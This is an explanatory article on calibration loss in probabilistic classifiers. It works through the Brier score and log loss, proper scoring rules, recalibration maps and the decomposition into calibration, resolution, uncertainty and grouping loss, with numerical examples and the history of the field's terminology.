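# Calibration loss: the part of a classifier's Brier score that recalibration can remove

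## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and calibration

A probabilistic classifier is a program that takes a case, such as an email, a medical scan or a weather map, and outputs a probability for each possible outcome. Weather forecasters issued such probabilities by hand long before machine learning existed. Spam filters, medical risk models and image-labeling neural networks now output millions of them. The probability that a classifier outputs for a case is called the score.

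A classifier's scores can be poor in two ways. They can be miscalibrated, so events with a score of 0.8 may happen only 60% of the time. They can also fail to tell cases apart, giving much the same score to cases with different outcomes. Calibration loss measures the first problem. It is the amount by which the classifier's average penalty falls when we replace each distinct score with the value that minimizes that penalty, without changing the classifier itself.

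### Why a user wants the numbers to be right

A user who only wants the likelier of two outcomes needs to know only which side of 0.5 a score falls on. The exact score matters when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a false alarm costs four units and a missed event costs one. If the true probability of the event is p, acting costs 4(1 − p) on average and not acting costs p, so acting is better only when p exceeds 0.8. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and gives the general rule that the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

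The rule works directly only on scores that match observed frequencies. With other scores, the user has to search past data for a threshold that works, and repeat the search whenever the costs or the mix of cases changes.

One kind of classification error is usually worse than the other. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. In criminal sentencing, few people would equate a wrongful imprisonment with a wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, counts both errors equally, yet it was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 machine learning conferences whose papers they surveyed. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than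 5% used the log loss.

### The Brier score and the log loss

Write y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not, and s for the score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between them over n cases:

BS = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

If four cases have scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the event happened only in the middle two, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. Their mean, the Brier score, is 0.0375. The best possible Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1.

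The log loss, or cross-entropy, is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome. In the same four cases, those probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the log loss is 0.198 with natural logarithms.

The Brier score and the log loss differ most on confident mistakes. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen, the loss is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses this comparison to recommend the log loss where false confidence would be catastrophic. If the classifier gives the event a probability of 1, the Brier loss is 1 but the log loss is infinite, which makes the average log loss infinite however good the other forecasts are.

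Both measures can also be interpreted as weighted totals of decision costs. Suppose a user with cost ratio c acts whenever s > c, loses c by acting needlessly and loses 1 − c by missing an event. If the event does not happen, adding up the costs over users with all values of c, with a constant weight of 2, gives ∫₀ˢ 2c dc = s². If it does happen, the sum is (1 − s)². These are the Brier penalties for the two outcomes, so the Brier score is twice the average decision cost over users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which the integral requires. The log loss replaces the constant weight with 1/(c(1 − c)), as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains, following a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989. That weight grows without bound near 0 and 1, so users with very lopsided costs get the most weight.

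Some medical statisticians object that the Brier score averages evenly over all decision thresholds, including those that imply cost ratios no clinician would hold. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible interval of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

A reader who compares published Brier scores has to watch the scaling, since three are in use:

- The binary form above looks only at the probability of the event and runs from 0 to 1.
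- The summed form adds the squared errors over all classes, including "no event", and runs from 0 to 2. This is the original, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For two classes it is exactly twice the binary form.
- The averaged form divides the summed form by the number of classes K. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use it. For two classes it agrees with the binary form, but for a thousand classes it is a thousandth of the summed one.

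Software can switch between the summed and halved forms of the Brier score without warning. By default, *brier_score_loss* in the Python library scikit-learn halves the summed score for two classes but not for three or more. Recent papers also differ, and *RCProb* (2026), on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees, reports the summed form even for binary problems. Differences between Brier scores, including calibration loss, are also twice as large in the summed form for binary problems. The binary form is used below unless noted otherwise.

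### Proper scoring rules

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was concerned about forecasters who hedged. If a verification score rewards something other than a forecaster's honest opinion, the forecaster may report whatever scores best instead. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper scoring rule as a loss for which, when outcomes follow a distribution Q, no forecast has a lower expected loss than Q. The rule is strictly proper if Q is the only forecast that reaches the minimum.

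For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability of the event and s the score. Then

E[(s − Y)²] = p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = s² − 2ps + p

= (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected Brier penalty for forecasting s when the event has probability p is (s − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster has no influence over p(1 − p), and (s − p)² is zero only at s = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and an overconfident 0.9 has 0.25. The log loss is also strictly proper.

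Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, uses the same algebra to warn that a low Brier score does not prove good calibration and that scores from different populations are not comparable. Misjudging a probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability. Moving from cases with a true probability of 0.1 to cases with 0.2 adds 0.07, even if every forecast is perfect. The difficulty of the cases can therefore easily affect the score more than the quality of the forecasts does. When Hoessly simulated exactly correct forecasts for 1,000 cases, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the median Brier score was 0.167. By contrast, a forecaster who says 0.15 for events that happen 5% of the time has an expected score of about 0.058, despite tripling the true probability.

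Absolute error, |s − Y|, is a plausible scoring rule but not a proper one. The notebook entry *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) includes an exercise to prove that its expected value is lowest when the forecast is 0 or 1. If p = 0.7, for example, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while forecasting 1 gives 0.30.

Ferrer and Ramos classify the error rate of a classifier that picks the most likely class as a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is less exact and lists accuracy as not proper. With two classes, forecasting the true probability minimizes the expected error rate, but so does any other forecast on the same side of 0.5. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish a forecast of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

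Strict propriety guarantees only that forecasting the true probabilities gives the uniquely best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two strictly proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, so the choice between the Brier score and the log loss can change which forecaster ranks higher.

### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier's scores are calibrated when, for every score s it gives, events with that score happen a fraction s of the time, that is, E[Y | S = s] = s. If the scores are not calibrated, replacing each one with the true frequency C = E[Y | S] would calibrate them, and C is called the calibrated score.

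Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

Discrimination is the ability to give different scores to cases with different outcomes. It depends on the order of the scores, not their numerical values. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard plots for calibration and discrimination. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against score, and calibrated scores lie on its diagonal. An ROC curve shows discrimination by plotting the share of events caught against the share of non-events falsely flagged as the threshold varies, so it also depends only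 on the order of the scores.

Calibration and the ability to tell the classes apart can each exist without the other. In an example of Brier's, it rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who says 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the days with that forecast, but the forecasts contain no information about which days were wet. Their binary Brier score is 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.21 (0.42 in Brier's summed form), the best that any constant forecast can reach. The real forecasts for those ten days scored 0.095 on the same binary scale. Ferrer and Ramos use the same kind of forecaster to argue that calibration alone should never decide which classifier to deploy.

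Now suppose a classifier gives 0.99 to each of the three wet days and 0.85 to each of the seven dry ones. A threshold of 0.9 separates wet from dry without a mistake, but the Brier score is 0.506, more than twice that of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.85 with 0 would reduce the score to zero. The Brier score always splits into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that remains.

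Real miscalibration is usually milder. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example with two classifiers that use a single measurement x, 1/(1 + e^(−0.05x)) and 1/(1 + e^(−0.01x)). At x = 40, the steeper one gives a probability of 0.88 and the flatter one 0.60. Both rank the cases in the same order, so their ROC curves are identical, but on the test data the steeper one is overconfident and the flatter one underconfident.

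With more than two classes, "calibration" can mean conditions of different strength. The weakest common one, confidence calibration, concerns only the probability of the class that the classifier ranks highest. A classifier that outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) for a group of cases whose true class frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30% meets this condition on that group, although its other two probabilities are each off by 30 percentage points. Classwise calibration requires each class's probability, considered separately, to match that class's frequency, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole vector to match.

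### Expected calibration error

Few cases share exactly the same score, so the most common measure of miscalibration sorts cases into bins. For M bins, with nₘ cases in bin m, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |ȳₘ − s̄ₘ|

where ȳₘ is the observed frequency of the event in the bin and s̄ₘ the mean score. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases and five bins:

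| Scores in bin | Cases | Mean score | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| above 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| above 0.6, to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 0.187, and the seven cases with scores above 0.6 and up to 0.8 account for 0.112 of it.

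*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized the confidence version of ECE in deep learning. This version bins cases by the probability of the top-ranked class and compares the average probability in each bin with the accuracy there. For the 30 cases above, which come from a three-class problem, it gives 0.212. An ECE is hard to interpret unless the version and number of bins are given.

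ECE also ignores discrimination. A forecaster who always says 0.3 has an ECE of zero if the event occurs 30% of the time. Ferrer and Ramos show that no proper scoring rule produces the absolute gap that ECE measures, so ECE cannot be a component of the Brier score or log loss.

### Recalibration maps

A recalibration map is a function that takes a finished classifier's scores and returns better probabilities. One fits it on held-out cases, because scores on the classifier's own training cases often look better calibrated than scores on new ones. These are the common maps:

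- Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the frequency of the event among the held-out cases there. It can follow a curve of any shape, but the output takes only as many values as there are bins.
- Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error. The data determine where the steps fall.
- Platt scaling, or logistic scaling, fits a logistic regression with two parameters, σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function and z is the classifier's raw output before its conversion to a probability. John Platt devised it for support vector machines, whose outputs are not probabilities at all. Applied straight to probabilities, it did little for the overconfident classifier of Silva Filho and colleagues, because its S-shaped curve pushes scores outward. Converting each score to its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), removes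 that restriction.
- Temperature scaling divides all the raw outputs of a neural network by one number T before the softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities toward an even split. The largest output stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. In the example with the measurement x, T = 5 turns the steep classifier into the flat one.
- The affine map on log scores, softmax(α log q + β), takes the vector q of class probabilities, multiplies its logarithms by one positive number α and adds a separate constant for each class. The constants can correct a classifier that systematically favours some classes, which a single temperature cannot do. With β = 0 the map is temperature scaling with T = 1/α, and with two classes it is Platt scaling on the log-odds.

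## The identity: loss before and after the best recalibration

Suppose a classifier gave a score of 0.9 to 400 cases, 280 of which were positive, and 0.2 to another 600, 60 of which were positive. Then 70% of the cases with a score of 0.9 were positive, and 10% of those with a score of 0.2, so both scores are too high. A real test set only provides estimates of these frequencies, but here we treat the 1,000 cases as the whole population to avoid sampling error. The calibrated score C is therefore exactly 0.7 where S is 0.9 and exactly 0.1 where S is 0.2.

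| Score S | Cases | Positive | Calibrated score C | Total squared error with S | Total squared error with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 0.7 | 100 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 | 54 |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | | 160 | 138 |

The Brier score is 0.160 with the raw scores and 0.138 after replacing each score with the observed frequency. The difference, 0.022, is the calibration loss, about 14% of the original Brier score.

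The mean squared gap between S and C is the same number. The gap is 0.2 for 40% of the cases and 0.1 for the other 60%, so its mean square is 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.016 + 0.006 = 0.022. The two calculations agree for every classifier.

### Splitting the Brier score in two

Write the error S − Y as (S − C) + (C − Y) and square it:

(S − Y)² = (S − C)² + 2(S − C)(C − Y) + (C − Y)²

Next, we average over all the cases that share one score. S and C are constant within such a group, so S − C factors out of the average of the cross term. This leaves the average of C − Y, which is zero because C is by definition the average of Y in the group. For instance, in the group with a score of 0.9, C − Y is −0.3 for the 280 positive cases and +0.7 for the 120 negative ones, so the sums are −84 and +84, which cancel.

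The term (C − Y)² equals (1 − C)² for a fraction C of the group and C² for the rest, so its average is C(1 − C)² + (1 − C)C² = C(1 − C). Averaging over the groups gives the identity:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

The calibration loss is E[(S − C)²] and the refinement loss is E[C(1 − C)]. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, proves the identity in much the same way, for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

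The squared gap can also be read as a decision cost. Take a user with cost ratio c, who loses c by acting needlessly and 1 − c by missing an event. On a case with a score of 0.9, and so a true frequency of 0.7, this user loses 0.3c on average by acting and 0.7(1 − c) by not acting. Acting is worse by c − 0.7. Users whose c lies between 0.7 and 0.9 act anyway, since the score exceeds their threshold. Adding up their extra losses with the constant weight of 2 that produces the Brier score gives

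∫ 2(c − 0.7) dc, from 0.7 to 0.9, = 0.04

which is the squared gap 0.2². For the Brier score, then, calibration loss is twice the extra cost of deciding by S rather than by C, averaged over users with evenly spread cost ratios.

### No recalibration map does better

Observed frequencies are an obvious replacement for the scores, but one might suspect that some cleverer relabeling would lower the Brier score further. None does. Let g be any function that turns a score into another probability. The derivation above used only the fact that S − C is constant among cases with the same score, and g(S) − C is constant there as well. The same steps therefore give

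E[(g(S) − Y)²] = E[(g(S) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

Only E[(g(S) − C)²] depends on g. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when g(S) = C. The lowest Brier score that any recalibration map can reach is thus E[C(1 − C)], and subtracting this from the Brier score of the raw scores gives

E[(S − Y)²] − min over g of E[(g(S) − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²]

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) also gives the loss added by an imperfect recalibration map g, which is E[(g(S) − C)²]. If a map sends 0.9 to 0.8 instead of 0.7 and correctly sends 0.2 to 0.1, it adds 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004, so the Brier score is 0.142 instead of 0.138.

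"Any function" includes functions that reverse the order of the scores. Suppose the classifier swapped its two scores, giving 0.2 to the 400 cases that are 70% positive and 0.9 to the 600 that are 10% positive. Its Brier score would be 0.622. The refinement loss would still be 0.138, since the classifier sorts the cases into the same two groups, and the other 0.484 would be calibration loss.

In practice, people fit maps from narrower families, which may leave much of the calibration loss in place. Temperature scaling moves all scores toward 0.5 or all scores away from it, but in the example 0.9 has to move toward 0.5 and 0.2 away from it. The best single temperature is about 1.08, and it lowers the Brier score only from 0.1600 to 0.1598. Platt scaling on the log-odds has a slope and an intercept, so it can fit two groups exactly. A slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −1.02 turn 0.9 into 0.7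 and 0.2 into 0.1, which removes the whole calibration loss of 0.022. With unlimited data, the drop in loss from the best map in a restricted family is therefore a lower bound on the calibration loss.

### Uncertainty and resolution

The refinement loss, 0.138 in the example, depends partly on the classifier and partly on how hard the outcomes are to predict in the first place. To separate the two, write π for the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The average of C is π, and the average of C² is π² plus the variance of C. Hence

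E[C(1 − C)] = E[C] − E[C²] = π(1 − π) − Var(C)

The uncertainty, π(1 − π), is the Brier score of a forecaster who gives the base rate to every case. With 340 positive cases in 1,000 it is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. The resolution, Var(C), is the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. Here it is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.34)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.34)² = 0.0864, and 0.2244 − 0.0864 = 0.138, as before. With the calibration loss put back, the full formula is

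Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration loss

0.160 = 0.2244 − 0.0864 + 0.022

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, points out that all of these terms can be computed from the Brier scores of the raw forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and a constant reference forecast. The calibration loss is the raw score minus the recalibrated score, the resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score, and the uncertainty is the reference score itself.

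A classifier has a lower Brier score than a constant prediction of the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its calibration loss. In the example, it does so by 0.0864 − 0.022 = 0.0644. When resolution is modest, calibration loss can easily exceed it, and the raw scores are then worse than the constant prediction even though the classifier does tell the cases apart.

To compare forecasters who saw different cases, we have to subtract the uncertainty from each one's Brier score. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first has the better score, but only 10% of that doctor's patients had the disease, so the uncertainty was 0.09 and the score was 0.04 worse than a constant forecast of 0.1 would have earned. Among the second doctor's patients, 45% had the disease, so the uncertainty was 0.2475 and the score was 0.0175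 better than a constant forecast of 0.45 would have earned.

Resolution depends on how the forecaster sorts cases into groups, not on the probabilities assigned to those groups. In an absurd but correct example from Yates, a stock analyst uses only even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) for days when the market will rise and only odd tenths for the other days. The numbers make no sense as probabilities, but no forecast value covers both kinds of day, so the refinement loss is zero and the resolution is as high as it can be. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, treat good sorting as the mark of expertise, on the grounds that a forecaster can always make the calibration loss arbitrarily small.

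### Any proper scoring rule

Squares played a smaller part in the argument than it may seem. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the same split for every strictly proper scoring rule. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss of forecasting p when the outcome follows the distribution q. Two quantities come from it:

- The entropy e(q) = L(q, q) is the expected loss of forecasting the true distribution, which is the lowest loss possible when outcomes follow q.
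- The divergence d(p, q) = L(p, q) − L(q, q) is the extra loss from forecasting p instead. For a proper scoring rule it is never negative, and for a strictly proper one it is zero only when p = q.

Among cases with the same score S, outcomes follow C, so the average loss there is L(S, C), which is d(S, C) + e(C). Averaging over all scores gives

E[loss] = E[d(S, C)] + E[e(C)]

where E[d(S, C)] is the calibration loss and E[e(C)] the refinement loss. The version with uncertainty and resolution follows because L(p, q) is linear in q. The constant forecast π has an average loss of e(π), and measured group by group that loss is also E[d(π, C)] + E[e(C)]. So E[e(C)] = e(π) − E[d(π, C)], uncertainty minus resolution.

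For the Brier score d(s, c) is (s − c)² and e(c) is c(1 − c), and the earlier formulas return. For the log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and e is Shannon's entropy:

d(s, c) = c ln(c/s) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − s))

e(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

The 1,000 cases give these values:

| Quantity | Brier score | Log loss |
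|---|---|---|
| Loss of the raw scores | 0.1600 | 0.5229 |
| Calibration loss | 0.0220 | 0.0835 |
| Refinement loss | 0.1380 | 0.4394 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2244 | 0.6410 |
| Resolution | 0.0864 | 0.2016 |

The two columns have different units, so 0.0835 does not mean worse calibration than 0.0220. As shares of the raw loss, the two values are 16% and 14%.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. Scoring 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.7 adds 0.154 to the expected log loss, while scoring 0.7 when the true frequency is 0.9 adds 0.116. Overconfidence gets the larger penalty here, whereas the Brier penalty is 0.04 in both cases. Under log loss, resolution is the mutual information between score and outcome, which is the average amount by which knowing the score reduces the entropy of the outcome.

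The reference forecast can be something other than the base rate. Siegert computes the same differences for forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983–2009, using a proper score for continuous quantities. The raw forecasts scored 0.138 K and the recalibrated ones 0.136 K. The distribution of all past summers scored 0.215 K, so the resolution relative to it was 0.079 K. Summers had been getting warmer, however, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179 K, which reduced the resolution to 0.043 K. The calibration loss was 0.0016 K in both cases because it doesn't depend on the reference forecast.

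### The theorem on the minimum

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, put the result in its most general form and use it to decide when to stop training a classifier. Their Theorem 3.4 covers any number of classes and any proper loss. In the notation used here, with g ranging over all (measurable) functions of the score, it reads:

- refinement loss = min over g of E[loss of g(S)]
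- calibration loss = E[loss of S] − min over g of E[loss of g(S)]
- uncertainty = min over constant forecasts of E[loss]
- resolution = uncertainty − min over g of E[loss of g(S)]

The map g(S) = C reaches the minimum over g, and the base rates of the classes reach the minimum over constants. If the loss is strictly proper, no other map reaches the minimum, except maps that differ from it only on a set of scores with probability zero.

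The proof has four steps.

1. Replace the outcome Y by C inside the loss. This leaves the average unchanged, E[loss(g(S), Y)] = E[L(g(S), C)], because g(S) is fixed among cases with the same score and L is linear in its second argument.
2. Apply the definition of a proper loss to each score separately. No forecast beats the true distribution, so L(g(S), C) ≥ L(C, C).
3. Note that L(C, C) is the expected loss of the particular map g(S) = C. The bound is therefore a minimum that a real map attains, and it equals E[e(C)], the refinement loss. Since total loss is calibration loss plus refinement loss, the formula for calibration loss follows by subtraction.
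4. Repeat the argument with a score that is the same for every case. The only maps left are constants, the best constant is the base rate, and its loss is the uncertainty. Subtracting the refinement loss gives the resolution.

Parts of this identity were already known. Siegert wrote the calibration term as a difference between two Brier scores, and Ferrer and Ramos define calibration loss as the improvement that recalibration would bring. In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues showed that a binary classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its scores lowers its expected proper loss. Berta and colleagues extend this result by proving, for any number of classes, that the best relabeling lowers the expected proper loss by the expected divergence between S and C.

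Strict propriety matters because a loss that is proper but not strictly proper can miss miscalibration. The error rate at a threshold of 0.5 is such a loss. In the example, it is 18% with the raw scores (120 false alarms and 60 missed events) and still 18% after recalibration, because 0.9 moves to 0.7 and 0.2 moves to 0.1 without either crossing the threshold. The calibration loss under the error rate is therefore zero, although both raw scores are miscalibrated.

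The theorem shows that two definitions of calibration loss, as the distance from S to C and as an avoidable loss, are equal. The definitions differ outside proper losses. The distance definition also allows the average absolute gap behind the expected calibration error, which is 0.14 in the example. The avoidable-loss definition extends, as Berta and colleagues note, to losses that are not proper and to the prediction of quantities. The refinement loss and the resolution make sense even for outputs that are not probabilities, such as the values in a neural network's hidden layer, because they need only the loss after the best map, whereas calibration loss also needs the loss of the raw output and so does not make sense for them.

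### More than two classes

With K classes S is a vector of K probabilities, Y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and C is the vector of class frequencies among the cases that received exactly the vector S. The summed form of the Brier score then splits as

E[Σₖ (Sₖ − Yₖ)²] = E[Σₖ (Sₖ − Cₖ)²] + E[Σₖ Cₖ(1 − Cₖ)]

Silva Filho and colleagues compute the two losses for ten cases and three classes. Four cases have the score vector (0.9, 0.1, 0) and class frequencies (0.75, 0.25, 0). The other six have the score vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and class frequencies (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). The calibration loss is 0.19 and the refinement loss is 0.52, which add up to the summed Brier score of 0.71. Under the log loss, the calibration loss is 0.29, the refinement loss is 0.83 and the total is 1.12.

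C is hard to measure because it depends on the whole vector. With ten or a thousand classes, almost no two cases receive the same vector, and the number of possible vectors grows so fast with K that grouping similar ones helps little. People therefore often measure one of two weaker quantities.

For each class k, the class-wise version compares Sₖ with the frequency of class k among all cases that have the same Sₖ, whatever their other probabilities are. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, write out uncertainty, resolution and calibration loss for every class in this way and average the Brier score over the classes. The class-wise version allows only recalibration maps that compute a class's new probability from that class's old one.

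Errors that depend on the rest of the vector can cancel in the class-wise version. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Score vector | Cases of class 1 | Cases of class 2 | Cases of class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Twenty cases have a probability of 0.4 for class 1, and 3 + 5 = 8 of them belong to it, which is exactly 40%. The observed frequency also matches for every other class and probability, so the class-wise calibration loss is zero. But within each group, two of the vector's three probabilities are off by 0.1, so the full calibration loss is 0.02 in the summed form. Replacing the vectors with the group frequencies would lower the summed Brier score from 0.585 to 0.565. The total of the class-wise losses cannot exceed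 the full calibration loss, because merging groups can cancel errors but cannot add any.

The top-label version measures departures from confidence calibration, so it ignores every probability below the highest. In its usual form it also ignores which class has the highest probability. In the 40 cases above, the top probability is 0.6 in twenty cases, of which twelve are right, and 0.4 in the other twenty, of which seven are right. The second group's accuracy is 0.35 rather than 0.4, so the top-label calibration loss is 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125, a sixteenth of the full calibration loss.

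Silva Filho and colleagues describe the three versions as equivalent when there are only two classes. For the top-label version, that holds only if one separates the cases predicted positive from those predicted negative. Suppose half the cases score 0.9 and are positive 80% of the time, and the other half score 0.1 and are never positive. The top probability is 0.9 for every case, and the predicted class is right 80% of the time in the first half and 100% in the second, or 90% overall. The top-label calibration loss is therefore zero, but both scores are off by 0.1, so the ordinary binary calibration loss is 0.01.

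### History and rival names

Brier had the idea of recalibration in 1950 but not the formula. He grouped 85 rain forecasts by probability and listed how often it rained in each group. It rained on only half the occasions when the forecast was 0.8 or higher, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into calibration loss and refinement loss in 1963. His formula is for forecasts that take a limited set of values, such as tenths, and sums over those values as in the example above. Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, divided the refinement loss into uncertainty and resolution in 1973, and his three-term version became standard in weather forecasting. Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert adds and subtracts the Brier scores of the recalibrated and reference forecasts, which takes one line, and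 then briefly checks that the differences match Murphy's terms.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, go beyond the Brier score and prove that any proper score for binary events is the sum of a part that measures calibration and a part that measures refinement. Higher scores are better in their convention, so the calibration part is zero for a calibrated forecaster and negative for others. The term "refinement" comes from a way of ranking calibrated forecasters, in which forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could add random noise to produce calibrated forecasts distributed like B's. Some pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked this way. A strictly proper score ranks those pairs too, but different scores may rank them differently.

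Bröcker's paper, which appeared in a meteorological journal in 2009, extended the split to any finite number of outcomes. He remarks that he learned of DeGroot and Fienberg's binary result late, and that atmospheric scientists did not seem to know it well. The fields had worked in parallel for a quarter of a century, and their vocabularies differ accordingly:

| Source | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Resolution |
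|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | validity, also reliability | sharpness, also resolution | no separate term |
| Murphy | reliability | no separate term | resolution |
| Yates | reliability-in-the-small | Sanders resolution | Murphy resolution |
| DeGroot and Fienberg | calibration | refinement | no separate term |
| Bröcker | reliability | average entropy | resolution, also sharpness |
| Dimitriadis and colleagues | miscalibration | no separate term | discrimination |
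| Berta and colleagues | calibration error | refinement error | sharpness |

"Resolution" and "sharpness" each appear in two columns with opposite meanings. A forecaster wants Sanders's resolution to be low and Murphy's to be high, so Yates added their names to the terms to prevent confusion. The best possible "reliability" is zero, although the word suggests that more would be better. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* calls the refinement loss the potential score, meaning the best score that recalibration could obtain.

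The name "calibration loss" for the improvement that recalibration would bring comes from work on speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker. Ferrer and Ramos attribute a binary version of the measure, which forensic scientists later adopted, to a 2006 paper by Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez.

Tasche uses "calibration loss" for a broader quantity, the gap between the score and the true probability given all the features of a case. This includes the grouping loss, which arises when cases with different true probabilities share a score and which no recalibration map can remove. Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, two machine learning researchers, had called the part that matches E[(S − C)²] the group-wise calibration loss.

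## What recalibration can and cannot remove

A recalibration map takes only the score as input, so it gives the same output to every case with that score. If those cases have different true probabilities, no map can output the correct probability for all of them.

In the running example, 400 cases had a score of 0.9 and were 70% positive, and 600 had a score of 0.2 and were 10% positive. Suppose that 200 of the 400 have a true probability of 0.95 and the other 200 have 0.45, while each of the 600 has a true probability of 0.1. The group averages are still 0.7 and 0.1, so neither the calibrated scores nor the calibration loss changes.

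### Grouping loss and irreducible loss

Write X for the input features of a case and Q = E[Y | X] for its true probability given those features. Among cases with the same score, the average of Q is C, and the average of Q² is C² plus the variance of Q. Therefore

C(1 − C) = E[Q(1 − Q) | S] + Var(Q | S)

Averaging over all scores splits the refinement loss in two:

E[C(1 − C)] = E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

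The grouping loss, E[(C − Q)²], comes from giving one score to cases whose true probabilities differ. In the example, Q lies 0.25 away from C for 40% of the cases, so the grouping loss is 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.025. The irreducible loss, E[Q(1 − Q)], is the loss of a classifier that outputs Q itself, and no classifier with the same features can do better. Here it is 0.2 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.2475 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.113. With the calibration loss, the Brier score is

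0.160 = 0.022 + 0.025 + 0.113

Perfect recalibration lowers the Brier score to 0.138. Getting from there to 0.113 takes a different classifier.

The irreducible loss is irreducible only for the given features. If one more measurement showed that half of the 200 cases with Q = 0.45 have a probability of 0.9 and the other half have a probability of 0, then 0.2 × 0.45² = 0.0405 of the 0.113 would become avoidable. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add this as a further term in the decomposition. They also show that, under the log loss, the grouping loss is the information that the features still carry about the outcome once the score is known.

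The grouping loss is zero exactly when the true probability Q is a function of the score. Any score that strictly increases with Q meets this condition, however wrong its values are. Tasche warns that the common practice of first building a score to rank the cases and then calibrating it risks losing accuracy when the ranking is wrong.

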